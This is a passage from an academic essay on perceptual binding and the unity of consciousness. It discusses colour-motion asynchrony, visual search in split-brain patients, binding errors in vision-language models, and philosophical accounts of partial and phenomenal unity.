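| 100 ms after | 60% | 100% |
| 125 ms after | 50% | 90% |

The first and last rows are the most informative because red goes with "up" on the screen exactly as often as with "down", but people with this lag would strongly favour one pairing. The formula also shows why the effect needs fairly fast changes. If each colour and direction lasted 2.5 seconds, the 60% in the second row would become 96%, and hardly anyone would notice a mismatch. Moutoussis puts the useful range at one to two cycles per second. Above about five cycles per second, people can still identify the colours and the directions but can't pair them.

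In a second study, Moutoussis and Zeki got the same result when the colours and the motion belonged to different objects. They also found that people perceive the orientation of lines after colour but before motion. Estimates of the delays vary somewhat; Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, reports that people perceive colour 40 milliseconds before orientation and about 80 milliseconds before motion.

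The effect doesn't seem to come from the way people answer. Arnold, Clifford and Wenderoth (2001), in *Asynchronous processing in vision*, measured it without asking people to report the pairings. After someone has watched a pattern rotate to the right whenever it was red and to the left whenever it was green, a stationary red pattern seems to rotate left. If people perceived the pairings correctly, this aftereffect should be strongest when colour and direction change together, and absent when the colour changes halfway through each movement. Instead, the aftereffects matched the pairings people would see if they perceived colour before motion.

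### Zeki's argument

In *The disunity of consciousness* (2003), Zeki proposed that there are many consciousnesses, "distributed in time and space". His argument, which he developed over several papers with Moutoussis and with Andreas Bartels, runs roughly as follows:

1. Different areas of the visual brain process colour and motion.
2. These areas take different amounts of time, and no mechanism makes the faster one wait for the slower. If there were one, people would not misbind features that appear together.
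3. A person becomes aware of each feature when the area that processes it has finished.
4. Awareness of colour and awareness of motion therefore arise in different places and at different times. Each is a "micro-consciousness" of its own.
5. The brain joins the micro-consciousnesses only afterwards.

Zeki accepts that people end up with a unified experience. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* describes three successive levels of consciousness in his account, the last of which is the unified experience. In 2015 he suggested that the joining happens after perception and outside the visual brain.

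Zeki claims that the experience of the colour and the experience of the motion are not at first parts of one experience, so they lack phenomenal unity. This goes well beyond claiming a failure of object unity, in which someone experiences a colour as belonging to the wrong thing.

### Matching changes

In 2002, the vision scientists Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston proposed a different explanation, that the brain marks the times of conspicuous changes and then matches the marks for different features. A change from red to green is a simple switch, but a reversal of direction is a change in how position is changing, which may be harder for the visual system to detect. If the brain misses the reversals, or tends to match changes of the same type, it will pair colours with the wrong directions even if people become aware of motion as quickly as colour.

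Nishida and Johnston supported their account with several results. People responded as quickly to a change of direction as to a change of colour, and they could judge accurately which came first. The apparent time difference shrank when the changes were slow, and it reversed when the colour drifted gradually while the object jumped between two positions.

Moutoussis replies that slow changes dilute the effect. That explains why people make fewer wrong pairings, as in the example with 2.5 seconds, but a fixed lag of 100 milliseconds should still appear when people judge which change came first. He has three stronger replies. Detecting a reversal on the screen takes only one frame, about 14 milliseconds, more than detecting a change of colour. People also misbind colour and orientation, although both of these change in the simple way. In an experiment by Arnold and Clifford, the lag was largest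 when the two directions were opposite and smaller when they were closer together. Direction changed in both cases, so the type of change can't explain the difference. Neurons that respond to opposite directions inhibit each other most, which may slow the processing of motion.

Processing time therefore probably contributes to the lag. Moutoussis notes that even a later version of the matching theory includes this contribution. But the size of the lag depends on the question people are asked. In *A paradox of temporal perception revealed by a stimulus oscillating in colour and orientation*, Clifford, Arnold and Pearson (2003) found that colour seemed to come before orientation when people paired the features of a display, but there was no difference when they judged which feature changed first in the same display.

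If people became aware of colour before motion and compared the times, both judgments should show colour leading. Moutoussis suggests that people detect both changes equally fast but take longer to work out the new direction than the new colour. This is plausible, but it makes the claim more modest, since people would then notice both changes at the same time.

Holcombe and Cavanagh found that a cue can also remove the lag. They briefly flashed a ring around one of several groups of moving dots and asked people to report the colour and direction they saw inside it. Moutoussis objects that the ring lasted for only half a cycle, so there was often no earlier colour or direction to misbind, and that the main result came from three people.

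### The time of an experience and the time experienced

A more general objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne, who in 1992 distinguished when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. These times can differ, just as a historian can write about 1815 before writing about 1812 without implying that 1815 came first. *Probing perceptual asynchrony* (2002), a commentary on Nishida and Johnston's work, draws a similar distinction between coding when events happen and representing the events themselves.

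An experiment by Moradi and Shimojo shows how this might work in vision. In a display of red and green dots, some dots turned grey and started to move. When they stopped, they either returned to their old colour or switched to the other one. People reported that the dots had the final colour while moving, which means people assigned the colour to a moment before it appeared. Moradi and Shimojo suggest that the visual system collects information for about 80 milliseconds after a change and dates the result to the beginning of that period. Moutoussis argues that this can't fully explain the original effect, because people misbind even when colour and direction change together.

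Moutoussis acknowledges that the argument for asynchronous awareness assumes both that processing produces a conscious experience at a definite time and that people experience an event as happening when they have the experience. He finds the alternatives vaguer than the problems they are meant to solve, and asks how a timing mechanism could access the results of several specialised areas when the brain has no place where everything comes together.

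That is a fair question for Nishida and Johnston, but it doesn't establish the second assumption. In the pairing task, people report which colour and direction seem to occur together. Their answers are evidence of how the brain represents the timing of events. They show when each experience occurs only if the second assumption holds.

### Misbinding that lasts

Wu, Kanai and Shimojo (2004), in *Steady-state misbinding of colour and motion*, found an error that lasts as long as people keep looking. In the middle of their display, red dots moved up and green dots moved down. Towards the edges, red dots moved down and green dots moved up. People who looked at the middle tended to see the red dots at the edges moving up as well. According to Caltech's *The Brain Can Make Errors in Reassembling the Color and Motion of Objects*, the brain rearranges the colours in the periphery to match what it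 sees in the centre of vision.

The illusion supports Zeki's premise that the visual system handles colour and motion separately enough to recombine them wrongly, but not the rest of his argument, because a lag in perceiving motion can't produce the illusion. Both colours and both directions are on the screen the whole time, so if people perceived all the motion 100 milliseconds late, they would still have the same colours and directions to pair. The illusion is also an exception to Zeki's view that people misbind features only over very short periods.

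Wu and colleagues' finding is a more serious problem for Moutoussis and Zeki's 2004 suggestion that the brain doesn't bind colour and motion at all, and that people experience the two as belonging together simply because they occur at the same time. In Wu and colleagues' display, timing doesn't determine whether red goes with "up" or "down". Some other process must pair them, and it evidently applies information from the centre of the display to the edges. The resulting pairing is wrong, but the process still combines colour with motion and one part of the scene with another, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the features remained separate.

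### From separate times to separate consciousnesses

Even if Zeki is right that people experience colour a tenth of a second before motion, it doesn't follow that the two experiences belong to different consciousnesses. When the sound of a film lags behind the picture, viewers hear each word slightly after they see the lips move, but at any moment they see and hear the film together. Similarly, someone could experience the present colour and a slightly older motion as parts of one experience. Phenomenal unity is a relation between experiences that a person has at the same time, whether or not the events they come from were simultaneous.

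People's answers in the pairing task fit this description, because they have to use both features to say that red went with "up". Moutoussis considers the idea that a person is only a temporary collection of mental events, but concedes that this does not explain why the colour he sees is not bound to the motion that someone else sees. He tentatively suggests that the reason is that his own mental events share a brain.

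A lag between two perceptions isn't good evidence that separate brain areas process them. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki (2014) showed people dots that alternated between moving up and down on one side and between moving up and right on the other. People perceived the changes between up and right earlier, although the same visual areas process both kinds of motion. Lo and Zeki attribute this lag to different processing times, which supports their explanation of the lag between colour and motion. But if every lag meant a separate consciousness, there would have to be several for motion alone.

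*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* adds that the response times of different visual areas in macaque monkeys differ by no more than 20 milliseconds, much less than the lags in people's pairings of colour and motion. The comparison isn't conclusive, since an area that responds early may still need time to finish processing.

In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, Bayne (2010) criticises the idea of micro-consciousnesses. He argues that if colour and motion were conscious on their own before the brain joined them, people should sometimes experience one without the other. Bayne thinks this doesn't happen for most perceptual features, though he allows exceptions such as anxiety that isn't about anything. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* makes a similar but narrower claim, that people are never aware of a shape without some surface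 colour, even if it is the wrong colour, but can be aware of a diffuse colour without a shape.

The patient R.M., who described colours as floating off to one side, may be a counterexample to Bayne's claim about loose features. But he apparently saw the floating colours and the letters as parts of the same scene, so his case doesn't show separate consciousnesses.

Bayne's other main objection is to the idea that the brain joins micro-consciousnesses into a whole. If it had a mechanism for this, brain damage should sometimes disable it and leave a person with unconnected fragments of experience. Bayne knows of no such disorder. This suggests that the mechanism doesn't exist, though the disorder would be hard to recognise because a person who had it might not be able to report it.

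Zeki could point out that activity in the motion area, V5 (or MT), is closely tied to the experience of motion. Bayne replies that this activity may determine what a person experiences without being enough to produce an experience. Nobody would expect an isolated slice of V5 to see anything, even with strong electrical stimulation. Bayne thinks the parts of an experience become conscious together, so they don't need to be joined afterwards.

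### What survives of the argument

If Nishida and Johnston are right, Zeki loses his evidence that people become aware of colour and motion at different times. If they are wrong but Dennett and Kinsbourne's distinction holds, the brain may well process colour faster than motion, but the pairings don't show when people experience either one. Zeki's inference from separate times to separate consciousnesses is weaker still, because it fails even if the lag measures exactly what he thinks it does.

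The evidence for specialised visual areas doesn't depend on any of this, and neither does the finding that people systematically misjudge which colour and motion occurred together. Different processing times also remain a good explanation of at least part of the lag. If so, the effect would be a distinct kind of binding error, in which both features reach the same report but one arrives late. Unlike errors from a capacity limit, it can occur with a single pattern whose colour and motion both change.

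## Visual search in split-brain patients

Zeki's argument is about people with intact brains. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy that drugs could not control. The corpus callosum normally lets the two hemispheres share what they receive. After the surgery, as in the TAXABLE example, each hemisphere receives only the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak. To show a display to only one hemisphere, experimenters ask the patient to look at a central dot and present the display to one side of it, often for only about 150 milliseconds, so that the eyes have no time to move.

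### Search rates

In 1989 and 1994, Luck, Hillyard, Mangun and Gazzaniga published experiments in which split-brain patients searched for a target among other items. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) summarises the 1994 results. Patients identified the target roughly twice as fast when the items were split evenly between the two sides as when they were all on one side. Ordinary observers were no faster when the items were split.

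The patients also did better than ordinary observers. According to *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients*, they searched evenly divided displays twice as fast. Brain surgery rarely improves performance on a task, so the result is hard to dismiss as a general effect of epilepsy or brain damage. If items were simply harder to recognise when they were all on one side, for example because of crowding, dividing the display should have helped the ordinary observers too, but it did not.

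Some illustrative numbers show why separate searches would double the rate. Suppose that a person checks items one by one, as people may do in ordinary conjunction search, and stops at the target. Each check takes 60 milliseconds, and everything else, such as pressing a key, takes 500. A search through m items checks (m + 1)/2 of them on average, so

time = 500 + 60 × (m + 1)/2

If one search covers a divided display of n items, m equals n. If each hemisphere searches only its own side, m is n/2, because the hemisphere that receives the target does not have to check the items on the other side.

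The hemispheres could also search separately but share limited processing resources. If each then worked at half speed, a check would take 120 milliseconds instead of 60. The table gives the average response times for all three possibilities when a target is present.

| Items in the divided display | One search | Two searches, shared supply | Two searches, separate supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 650 ms | 680 ms | 590 ms |
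| 8 | 770 ms | 800 ms | 650 ms |
| 16 | 1,010 ms | 1,040 ms | 770 ms |
| Each extra item | 30 ms | 30 ms | 15 ms |

Dividing the display between the hemispheres halves the search time added by each extra item only if each hemisphere has its own capacity. The patients' results therefore suggest that each hemisphere can search without slowing the other down, which is a stronger claim than that each does its own searching. The prediction would hold even if each hemisphere processed all its items at once, because dividing the display would still halve the number of items competing for its limited capacity.

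The hemispheres also seem to search differently. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that in three patients only the left hemisphere could limit its search to the relevant items, as people probably did in the Delft experiment when they ignored everything blue. The right hemisphere did not limit its search this way even when it searched faster than the left. A single search process covering both sides should have been able to do so on either side.

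### Answering without comparing notes

When there is no target, neither hemisphere sees enough of the display to establish that the answer is "no". *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) describes an experiment that suggests how patients manage anyway. Gazzaniga's colleague Jeffrey Holtzman showed two patients, J.W. and V.P., two letters and asked whether either was a vowel. With one letter on each side, they took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds on average if there was a vowel, but 1.5 to 1.7 seconds if both were consonants.

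Gazzaniga's explanation is that each hemisphere answers "yes" if it sees a vowel, and one of them answers "no" if neither has responded after a while. The patient then gives one sensible answer about the whole display, although neither hemisphere has received any information about the other's letter. Correct answers about both sides are therefore weak evidence that a single process has seen both.

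### Remembering two patterns at once

In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga had found another advantage for a split-brain patient in a memory task. They showed J.W. and two ordinary observers a grid of nine cells on each side of the screen. In each grid, an X appeared in four cells, one after another. After a pause, an X moved through one of the grids, and the observer had to say whether it followed the same path as before in that grid.

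In the easy condition, the Xs followed the same path in both grids, so an ordinary observer had to remember only one sequence of four positions. In the hard condition, the paths differed, so there were eight positions to remember. The ordinary observers did better than J.W. in the easy condition but fell to chance in the hard one, while J.W. did equally well in both. Gazzaniga explains that ordinary observers combined the two grids into one large problem, while each of J.W.'s hemispheres had a small problem of its own.

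The experiment is good evidence that J.W.'s two patterns did not interfere with each other, though it involved only one patient. It doesn't show that his hemispheres had separate resources. Each hemisphere had four positions to remember in both conditions, so the demand on any shared resources would have been the same. To test for sharing, researchers have to vary one hemisphere's load and measure the other's performance.

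Gazzaniga describes two experiments that did this, and both found signs of sharing:

- **Shapes:** Each hemisphere saw a series of three shapes. A hemisphere recognised its own shapes better when the other one saw a single shape three times than when it saw three different shapes.
- **Words:** One hemisphere learned a list of 10 words while the other learned 2, 10 or 20. Recognition of the 10-word list was better when the other list was shorter. The effect was statistically significant for J.W., and for J.W. and V.P. together, but not for V.P. alone.

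These results seem to conflict with the search rates, where the load on one side didn't appear to slow the other. But these tasks required people to remember shapes and words, and Gazzaniga suggests that the common supply matters mostly for memory and other later stages of a task, while simple perception uses little of it. If so, the hemispheres could search a display independently and still compete when they had to remember what was in it.

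### One focus of attention

The hemispheres of split-brain patients also share some control of attention. Gazzaniga reports an experiment in which J.W. judged whether a digit in a box on the left or right was odd or even. An arrow appeared on each side 1.5 seconds before the digit. J.W. responded faster when both arrows pointed to the correct box. When they pointed to different boxes, he was about as slow as when uninformative Xs replaced the arrows.

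J.W. seems to have had one focus of attention, which he could not divide. If each hemisphere could direct attention to its own side, he should have been ready for the digit in either box, and he was not. In other experiments, a cue on one side could direct a patient's attention to a place on the other side.

Directing attention to a place in advance and searching a display may rely on different systems. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, also contrast tasks such as search, which the separated hemispheres can apparently carry out independently, with attentional cueing, which seems to involve both. They cite, as a further sign of integration, an experiment in which the P300, an electrical brain response to visual targets, was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once. They consider it unresolved why surgery separates some of these functions and not others.

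### One agent or two

Volz and colleagues consider the search and memory results compelling evidence that the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient has its own stream of visual consciousness. Volz's coauthors include Hillyard and Gazzaniga, who worked on the original search experiments.

They were responding to Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), whose *Split brain* challenges the textbook account that these patients can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field and were well above chance at recognising its location, orientation and identity. They could answer with either hand or in speech, and how they answered made no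 difference, even when they were highly confident.

The same patients could not compare stimuli on opposite sides of the visual field. Pinto and colleagues conclude that surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) develops this into a model of one conscious agent who experiences two parallel, unintegrated streams of information.

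Volz and colleagues reply that one hemisphere can pass information to the other through behaviour, which they call cross-cueing. In a 1971 experiment, a patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. L.B. explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". A slight movement of the eyes or face might similarly convey a location, and patients who had surgery many years ago have had time to learn such methods.

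Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. When researchers showed J.W. "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. A drawing by one hand can therefore include what both hemispheres saw even if no process combined the two words.

Pinto and colleagues argue against cross-cueing because it should take time, and their patient responded about equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues reply that long practice, or one hemisphere controlling both hands, could explain the speed. They also note that Pinto and colleagues did not report response times for most of the experiments with spoken answers, where a delay would have been most revealing. So the responses alone don't establish that a single agent saw both sides.

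The search results don't show that there are two agents either. Pinto and colleagues point out that ordinary people sometimes benefit from divided displays too. For example, when people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks the objects on the opposite side, yet people experience all the objects together. Volz and colleagues reply that the ordinary observers in the search experiments showed no benefit. This is good reason to think the surgery caused the patients' independent searching, but such searching may not require two conscious agents. De Haan and colleagues note that many unconscious processes run independently even in an intact brain.

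Search also doesn't require combining the two sides, because a hemisphere that finds the target can respond without any information about the rest of the display. Faster search therefore shows that the hemispheres have separate capacities, but not that the rest of the brain is unable to use both results. The patients' failure to compare stimuli on opposite sides is better evidence of that inability, because they do well when both stimuli are on the same side.

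De Haan and colleagues report that some patients can nonetheless compare stimuli across the middle of the visual field, and that patients can often judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, D.D.C., who was very poor at matching stimuli on opposite sides but confident in his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately and in sequence. Connections below the cortex or cross-cueing could explain this.

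De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Volz and Hillyard, agree that the evidence can't yet show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. They also take seriously the possibility that two agents share some experiences but not others. In one test they propose, a patient chooses freely among four options and indicates the choice by imagining something, and researchers then decode the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents should often choose differently.

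### Patients with a few fibres left

Two studies from 2025 describe a new group of patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, B.T.'s surgeon had planned a complete cut but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

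The patients said how many fingers an experimenter held up on one side. They also felt a touch on one hand and indicated the place on that hand or the corresponding place on the other.

| Patient | Fingers on the right | Fingers on the left | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. (partial cut) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| N.R. | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
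| T.J. | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| L.J. | – | – | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

B.T. also judged correctly in 9 of 10 cases whether the number of fingers was the same on both sides. N.R. was correct in 4 of 10, when guessing would give 5. Bekir and colleagues think the results support the traditional account and cross-cueing as an explanation for Pinto and colleagues' findings.

Most of the scores come from very few trials, and a score that isn't significantly above chance doesn't show that no information passed between the hemispheres. For example, N.R. named three of five objects held in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure. T.J.'s score of 4 out of 30 is much more convincing evidence of failure.

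B.T. had also had more time to adapt, since he was first tested almost six years after surgery, and the others between six months and just under three years after theirs. Practice might therefore explain some of his success, but brain scans suggest that the remaining fibres matter. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a related study of the new patients, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated after partial cuts, but not after complete ones.

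If a centimetre of fibres is enough to restore a single search, B.T., like the ordinary observers in 1994, should gain nothing from having a display divided between the two sides. Bekir and colleagues did not test visual search.

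## Divided representation or limited capacity: the cases compared

Split-brain patients, people who glance at coloured letters and VLMs can all get a scene wrong even though they represent much of it correctly. Five questions help to tell whether such mistakes come from divided representation or from limited capacity:

1. Do errors become more common when objects share features?
2. Do features move to the wrong object, or do they go missing?
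3. Do the errors disappear when the system handles objects one at a time?
4. Do the errors follow a fixed boundary in the system, whatever the scene contains?
5. Does some part of the system hold the information that the answer needed?

The top two rows of the table give the answers each hypothesis predicts. A dash means that the experiments described earlier did not settle the question.

| Case | More errors with shared features? | Features exchanged or lost? | Does serial processing help? | Fixed boundary? | Information present but unused? |
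|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: capacity limit | Yes | Either | Yes | No | Either |
| Prediction: division between regions | No | Lost | No | Yes | Yes |
| People, brief displays | Probably | Exchanged, at a low rate | Yes | No | – |
| R.M. | – | Exchanged | No | Not in the visual field | Perhaps |
| VLMs that answer in text | Mostly | Both | Largely | None found | Often |
| CLIP, matching captions | Probably | Exchanged | – | Mismatch between its two encoders | Yes |
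| People, colour and motion | – | Exchanged between moments | Slower changes help | Perhaps between colour and motion | Perhaps |
| Split-brain patients | – | Lost to the side that answers | Sometimes | Yes, the middle of the visual field | Yes |

The split-brain patients best fit the predictions for a division, because only their errors clearly follow a boundary that stays in place when the scene changes. VLMs mostly fit the predictions for a capacity limit, though identical objects were not always the hardest for them to count.

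R.M.'s case is harder to classify. Looking for longer didn't help him, as we would expect if his representation were divided, but he still paired features correctly more often than chance. Damage to the process that singles out objects would explain both facts, because someone who can't attend to one object at a time can't use serial processing to correct binding errors. The fact that serial processing doesn't help is therefore weaker evidence of divided representation than it seems.

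Unused information doesn't distinguish the hypotheses very well either, because a single process with limited capacity can also leave information unused. Sperling's subjects apparently did this with most of the letters.

### The argument from exchanged features

The main argument for the capacity reading is that a binding error uses information from both objects. If a model reports a blue circle in a scene with a blue square and a red circle, a division between the two objects can't have caused the error. This assumes that the model did not guess or misperceive a single object. The assumption is fairly safe for people who swap the colours of letters, after correcting for guessing, and for the VLM false alarms that became common only when both of the target's features were in the image. But the argument doesn't apply to missed targets and wrong counts, which make up much of the evidence on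 VLMs.

The conclusion also rules out only a division between objects, not one between kinds of feature. Suppose one person can see only the colours in a scene and another only the shapes, and each writes one word on the same card. The card might read "blue circle" although neither person saw both features. A late reporting stage in a model could similarly combine the outputs of separate parts.

One check is how often the pairing is right. With n objects that all differ in colour and shape, the two writers would match a colour to the right shape only 1/n of the time. If a system knows the pairing on a share g of trials and pairs at random on the rest, its accuracy is

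A = g + (1 − g)/n, which gives g = (nA − 1)/(n − 1)

R.M. was 77% accurate with two letters, which gives g = 54%. CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 58% of the time, which gives g = 16%, so its choices come closest to what the card would show. A VLM that named the right colour for 80% of the shapes in a scene of five would have g = 75%.

A high g doesn't fully answer the objection, because each writer might also note where the feature was. A reader who sees "blue, left" and "circle, right" can work out that the two don't belong together. But that reader is using colour and shape together, so the system is not divided in the strict sense. The objection holds only if the reporting stage puts the outputs side by side and does nothing else with them.

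A stage that only passes on what each part has concluded separately would fail at comparisons. If two objects have the same colour on half of the trials, the colour of either one gives no clue to whether they match, so the stage would be right half the time. Split-brain patients often fail in this way when the objects are on opposite sides of the visual field, whereas VLMs can compare objects even across separate images.

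Errors can arise late in a VLM. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* and traced miscounts to the step that turns the last layer's representation into words. Training only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21%. The model still differs from the card, because the layers before that step could already have combined information from the whole image. The interventions in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* also count against the comparison, because they show that the attention heads that fetch a colour can take it from either object, depending on the position they receive.

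### Objects in separate images

Some models solved the analogies more accurately when Campbell and colleagues put the pair to match and the two possible answers in separate images. This result counts against a division between images.

However, a model could have solved some of these problems without comparing the images. The pair to match always shared a colour, a shape or both, so a pair with nothing in common was never the right answer. If the three kinds of pair were equally common, and so were the possible wrong answers, a model that saw only the two answer pairs could rule one out in a third of the problems and guess in the rest, for an accuracy of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67%. GPT-4v, GPT-4o and Claude scored at least 99%, so they must also have used the pair they had to match.

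*OneScene-Bench* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty in a counting task. Models have to count the distinct objects in two views of one scene. If one view contains everything in the other, a model can take the larger of the two counts. It has to combine the views only when each shows an object that the other doesn't.

Models can also mix up the contents of separate images. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models two pictures and asked them to choose the caption for one. If that picture showed yellow tulips and the other showed red roses, a model might choose "yellow tulips and red roses". When the other picture showed sunflowers instead, the wrong answer mentioned sunflowers. Across 500 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose almost at random between the right caption, the other picture's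 caption and a merged one, but it favoured the right caption when it saw the picture alone.

These errors assign an object to the wrong picture, not a colour to the wrong shape, but they show that the border between images doesn't stop models from mixing up the images' contents. Most models improved when Park and colleagues had them process each picture with the other covered in noise, then combined the results. The gain was small for Qwen3-VL-8B, which already did well on the easier of their tests.

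Separate images caused errors in Park and colleagues' experiment but helped in Campbell and colleagues'. Park and colleagues added a second picture to a question about one picture, so the models had more to represent, while Campbell and colleagues spread the same six shapes across separate images. Both results make sense if a model has some limits that apply within each image and others that apply to everything it receives.

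### The best case for disunity

The disunity reading is more convincing for stages of processing than for regions of a scene. In DINOv2, Huang and colleagues found nearly all of the binding information in the patch tokens and less than half in the summary token. A system that answers from the summary alone would still hold the pairings missing from it, spread over many tokens, but no later process could use them together. This fits the definition of representational disunity.

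VLMs that answer in text receive the patch tokens but may be unable to use everything in them. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next on ten-token-wide strips containing 6 to 20 objects. A simple classifier trained on the vision encoder's output got every count right on new strips. The language model was right at least 93% of the time with 6 or 8 objects, 27% of the time with 10, and never with 12 or more.

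The AllSpark Team attributes the failure to how densely the objects fill the tokens. But the strips were all the same width, so density and the number of objects increased together, and either could be the cause. As with other probes, the classifier's success doesn't show that the model itself can extract the count.

If any unused information counts as a division, the argument would also show that ordinary people are divided, because the human retina registers detail that never reaches their reports. In a split-brain patient, by contrast, each hemisphere uses its own information, so one writes "tax" while the other says "able".

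A comparable VLM would give the right pairing in one kind of answer and the wrong pairing in another. For example, it might reliably point to the blue square while saying that the image contains none. The small model that Pang and colleagues trained on Go stones partly fits this pattern, because it could match large quantities that it couldn't name. But it had never learned to use those numbers as answers for images. That explains the failure more simply than a barrier between two stores of information would.

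### Partial and indeterminate unity

A system could also be neither fully unified nor cleanly divided. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that conscious AI systems, if they are possible, might be like this. He starts from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once. People may have a single workspace, but an AI system could have several that overlap, so that the processes controlling its movements have access to some contents and the processes controlling its speech have access to others.

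Schwitzgebel describes someone on a wet park bench who sees trees, feels the damp and remembers when the trees were smaller, all in one experience. In an AI system, the sight might be unified with the damp, and the damp with the memory, but not the sight with the memory. Availability could also come in degrees, in which case there might be no definite answer to whether a content is conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks most other theories of consciousness allow for this too.

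Philosophers disagree about whether experience could be partly unified. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that the idea is incoherent, because there would be nothing it is like to have all of the subject's experiences at once. They quote Susan Hurley, who thought we shouldn't expect to be able to imagine partial unity, since there could be nothing it is like to have it.

Partial access is less mysterious, and researchers could test for it. They would take pairs of contents and check whether a model can use each pair together when nothing else competes for its capacity. The possibilities then come apart:

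- **Capacity limit:** Every pair works on its own, and errors appear only as the researchers add more contents.
- **Clean division:** The contents fall into groups, and pairs fail only when their members come from different groups.
- **Partial unity:** Some pairs always fail, even though both members work with some third content.

VLMs generally do well with two or three simple objects, which is evidence against permanent gaps between colour, shape and position. Gaps could still exist between contents that researchers rarely test together.

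Testing a pair might also create the unity that the test is supposed to detect. In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (2024), Schwitzgebel compares this to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door. A person who checks whether a sight and a thought belong to one experience may join them by checking. Similarly, a VLM that has to compare two objects may combine information it would otherwise have kept apart. This is a serious problem for claims about what a system is like when it isn't being queried, but it matters less for access unity, which requires only that the contents be available together.

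### Phenomenal binding in digital computers

The philosopher David Pearce holds that no digital computer can achieve phenomenal binding, the joining of many small elements into one experience. He thinks a network of separate processing units could at most be a collection of separate, minimal experiences. A VLM might then describe every scene perfectly without any subject seeing it. Pearce conjectures that brains achieve phenomenal binding through very brief quantum superpositions of neurons, but most physicists expect a warm brain to destroy such states far too quickly for them to affect how neurons signal.

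The distinction between performance and experience doesn't depend on the quantum proposal. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, distinguish phenomenal binding from functional binding, which allows a system to act on correctly combined information. They give two reasons why information processing in general can't explain phenomenal binding:

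- The brain processes information at many levels at once, from molecules to large networks, but a person's experience at a given moment has only one level.
- Information passes freely between processes that a person is aware of and processes that they are not aware of, so its flow doesn't mark where an experience ends.

They add that a system can achieve functional binding by working in sequence, but experiencing two words together requires both at once. If they are right, a VLM that learns to point at objects one by one has solved only the functional problem.

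Integrated information theory (IIT) offers an account of phenomenal binding that doesn't rely on Pearce's proposal. It measures how far the causes and effects of a set of physical units depend on the set as a whole. A set that scores higher than every other set it overlaps with is a "complex", and each complex has its own experience. Complexes never overlap, so every unit belongs to exactly one, which rules out the partial unity that Schwitzgebel describes.

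Because IIT's analysis depends on the causal structure of the hardware, the same VLM could give identical answers on two kinds of chip but involve different numbers of experiencing subjects. The theory also has difficulty with change over time. As activity in a brain shifts, the largest complex could move to a region that shares no units with the old one. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson ask whether the person would move with it or a new person would begin.

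Neither Pearce's view nor IIT implies that a VLM's representations are divided. A system without phenomenal binding could still match every colour to the right shape and use all its contents together.

It is also hard to know which systems have phenomenal binding if it makes no difference to performance. People say that they see a scene as a whole, but a computer without phenomenal binding could produce the same words. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson appeal to introspection instead, arguing that anyone who has experienced two words at once knows that some binding occurs. This is persuasive in one's own case but doesn't show which physical systems are capable of phenomenal binding.

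### Whether there is a subject to divide

Representational disunity requires only contents and processes that could use them, not a subject. A company, for example, can keep its records in two offices that never share them, whether or not the company has experiences. Another response to the binding errors is that a VLM has no subject, so the question of whether it is divided doesn't arise. That may be right about experience, but it doesn't rule out divided representation.

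The response raises the question of what counts as the system. It could be one pass through the layers, a whole written answer, or a model together with a tool for cropping images. A model that fails when it answers immediately but succeeds after pointing has a limit within a single pass that it overcomes over many passes. If the system includes both the model and its user, most of its contents are divided, since the user can't read the model's vectors. Claims about whether a VLM is divided are clearer when they specify the system.

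Counting subjects doesn't settle much even for people. Bayne and Chalmers point out that if a split-brain patient is two subjects, as the philosopher Roland Puccetti proposed, each could have a fully unified consciousness. Thomas Nagel thought our ordinary concept of a subject might not apply in such cases. On either view, the patients have the same difficulty comparing the two sides.

### A test with image tiles

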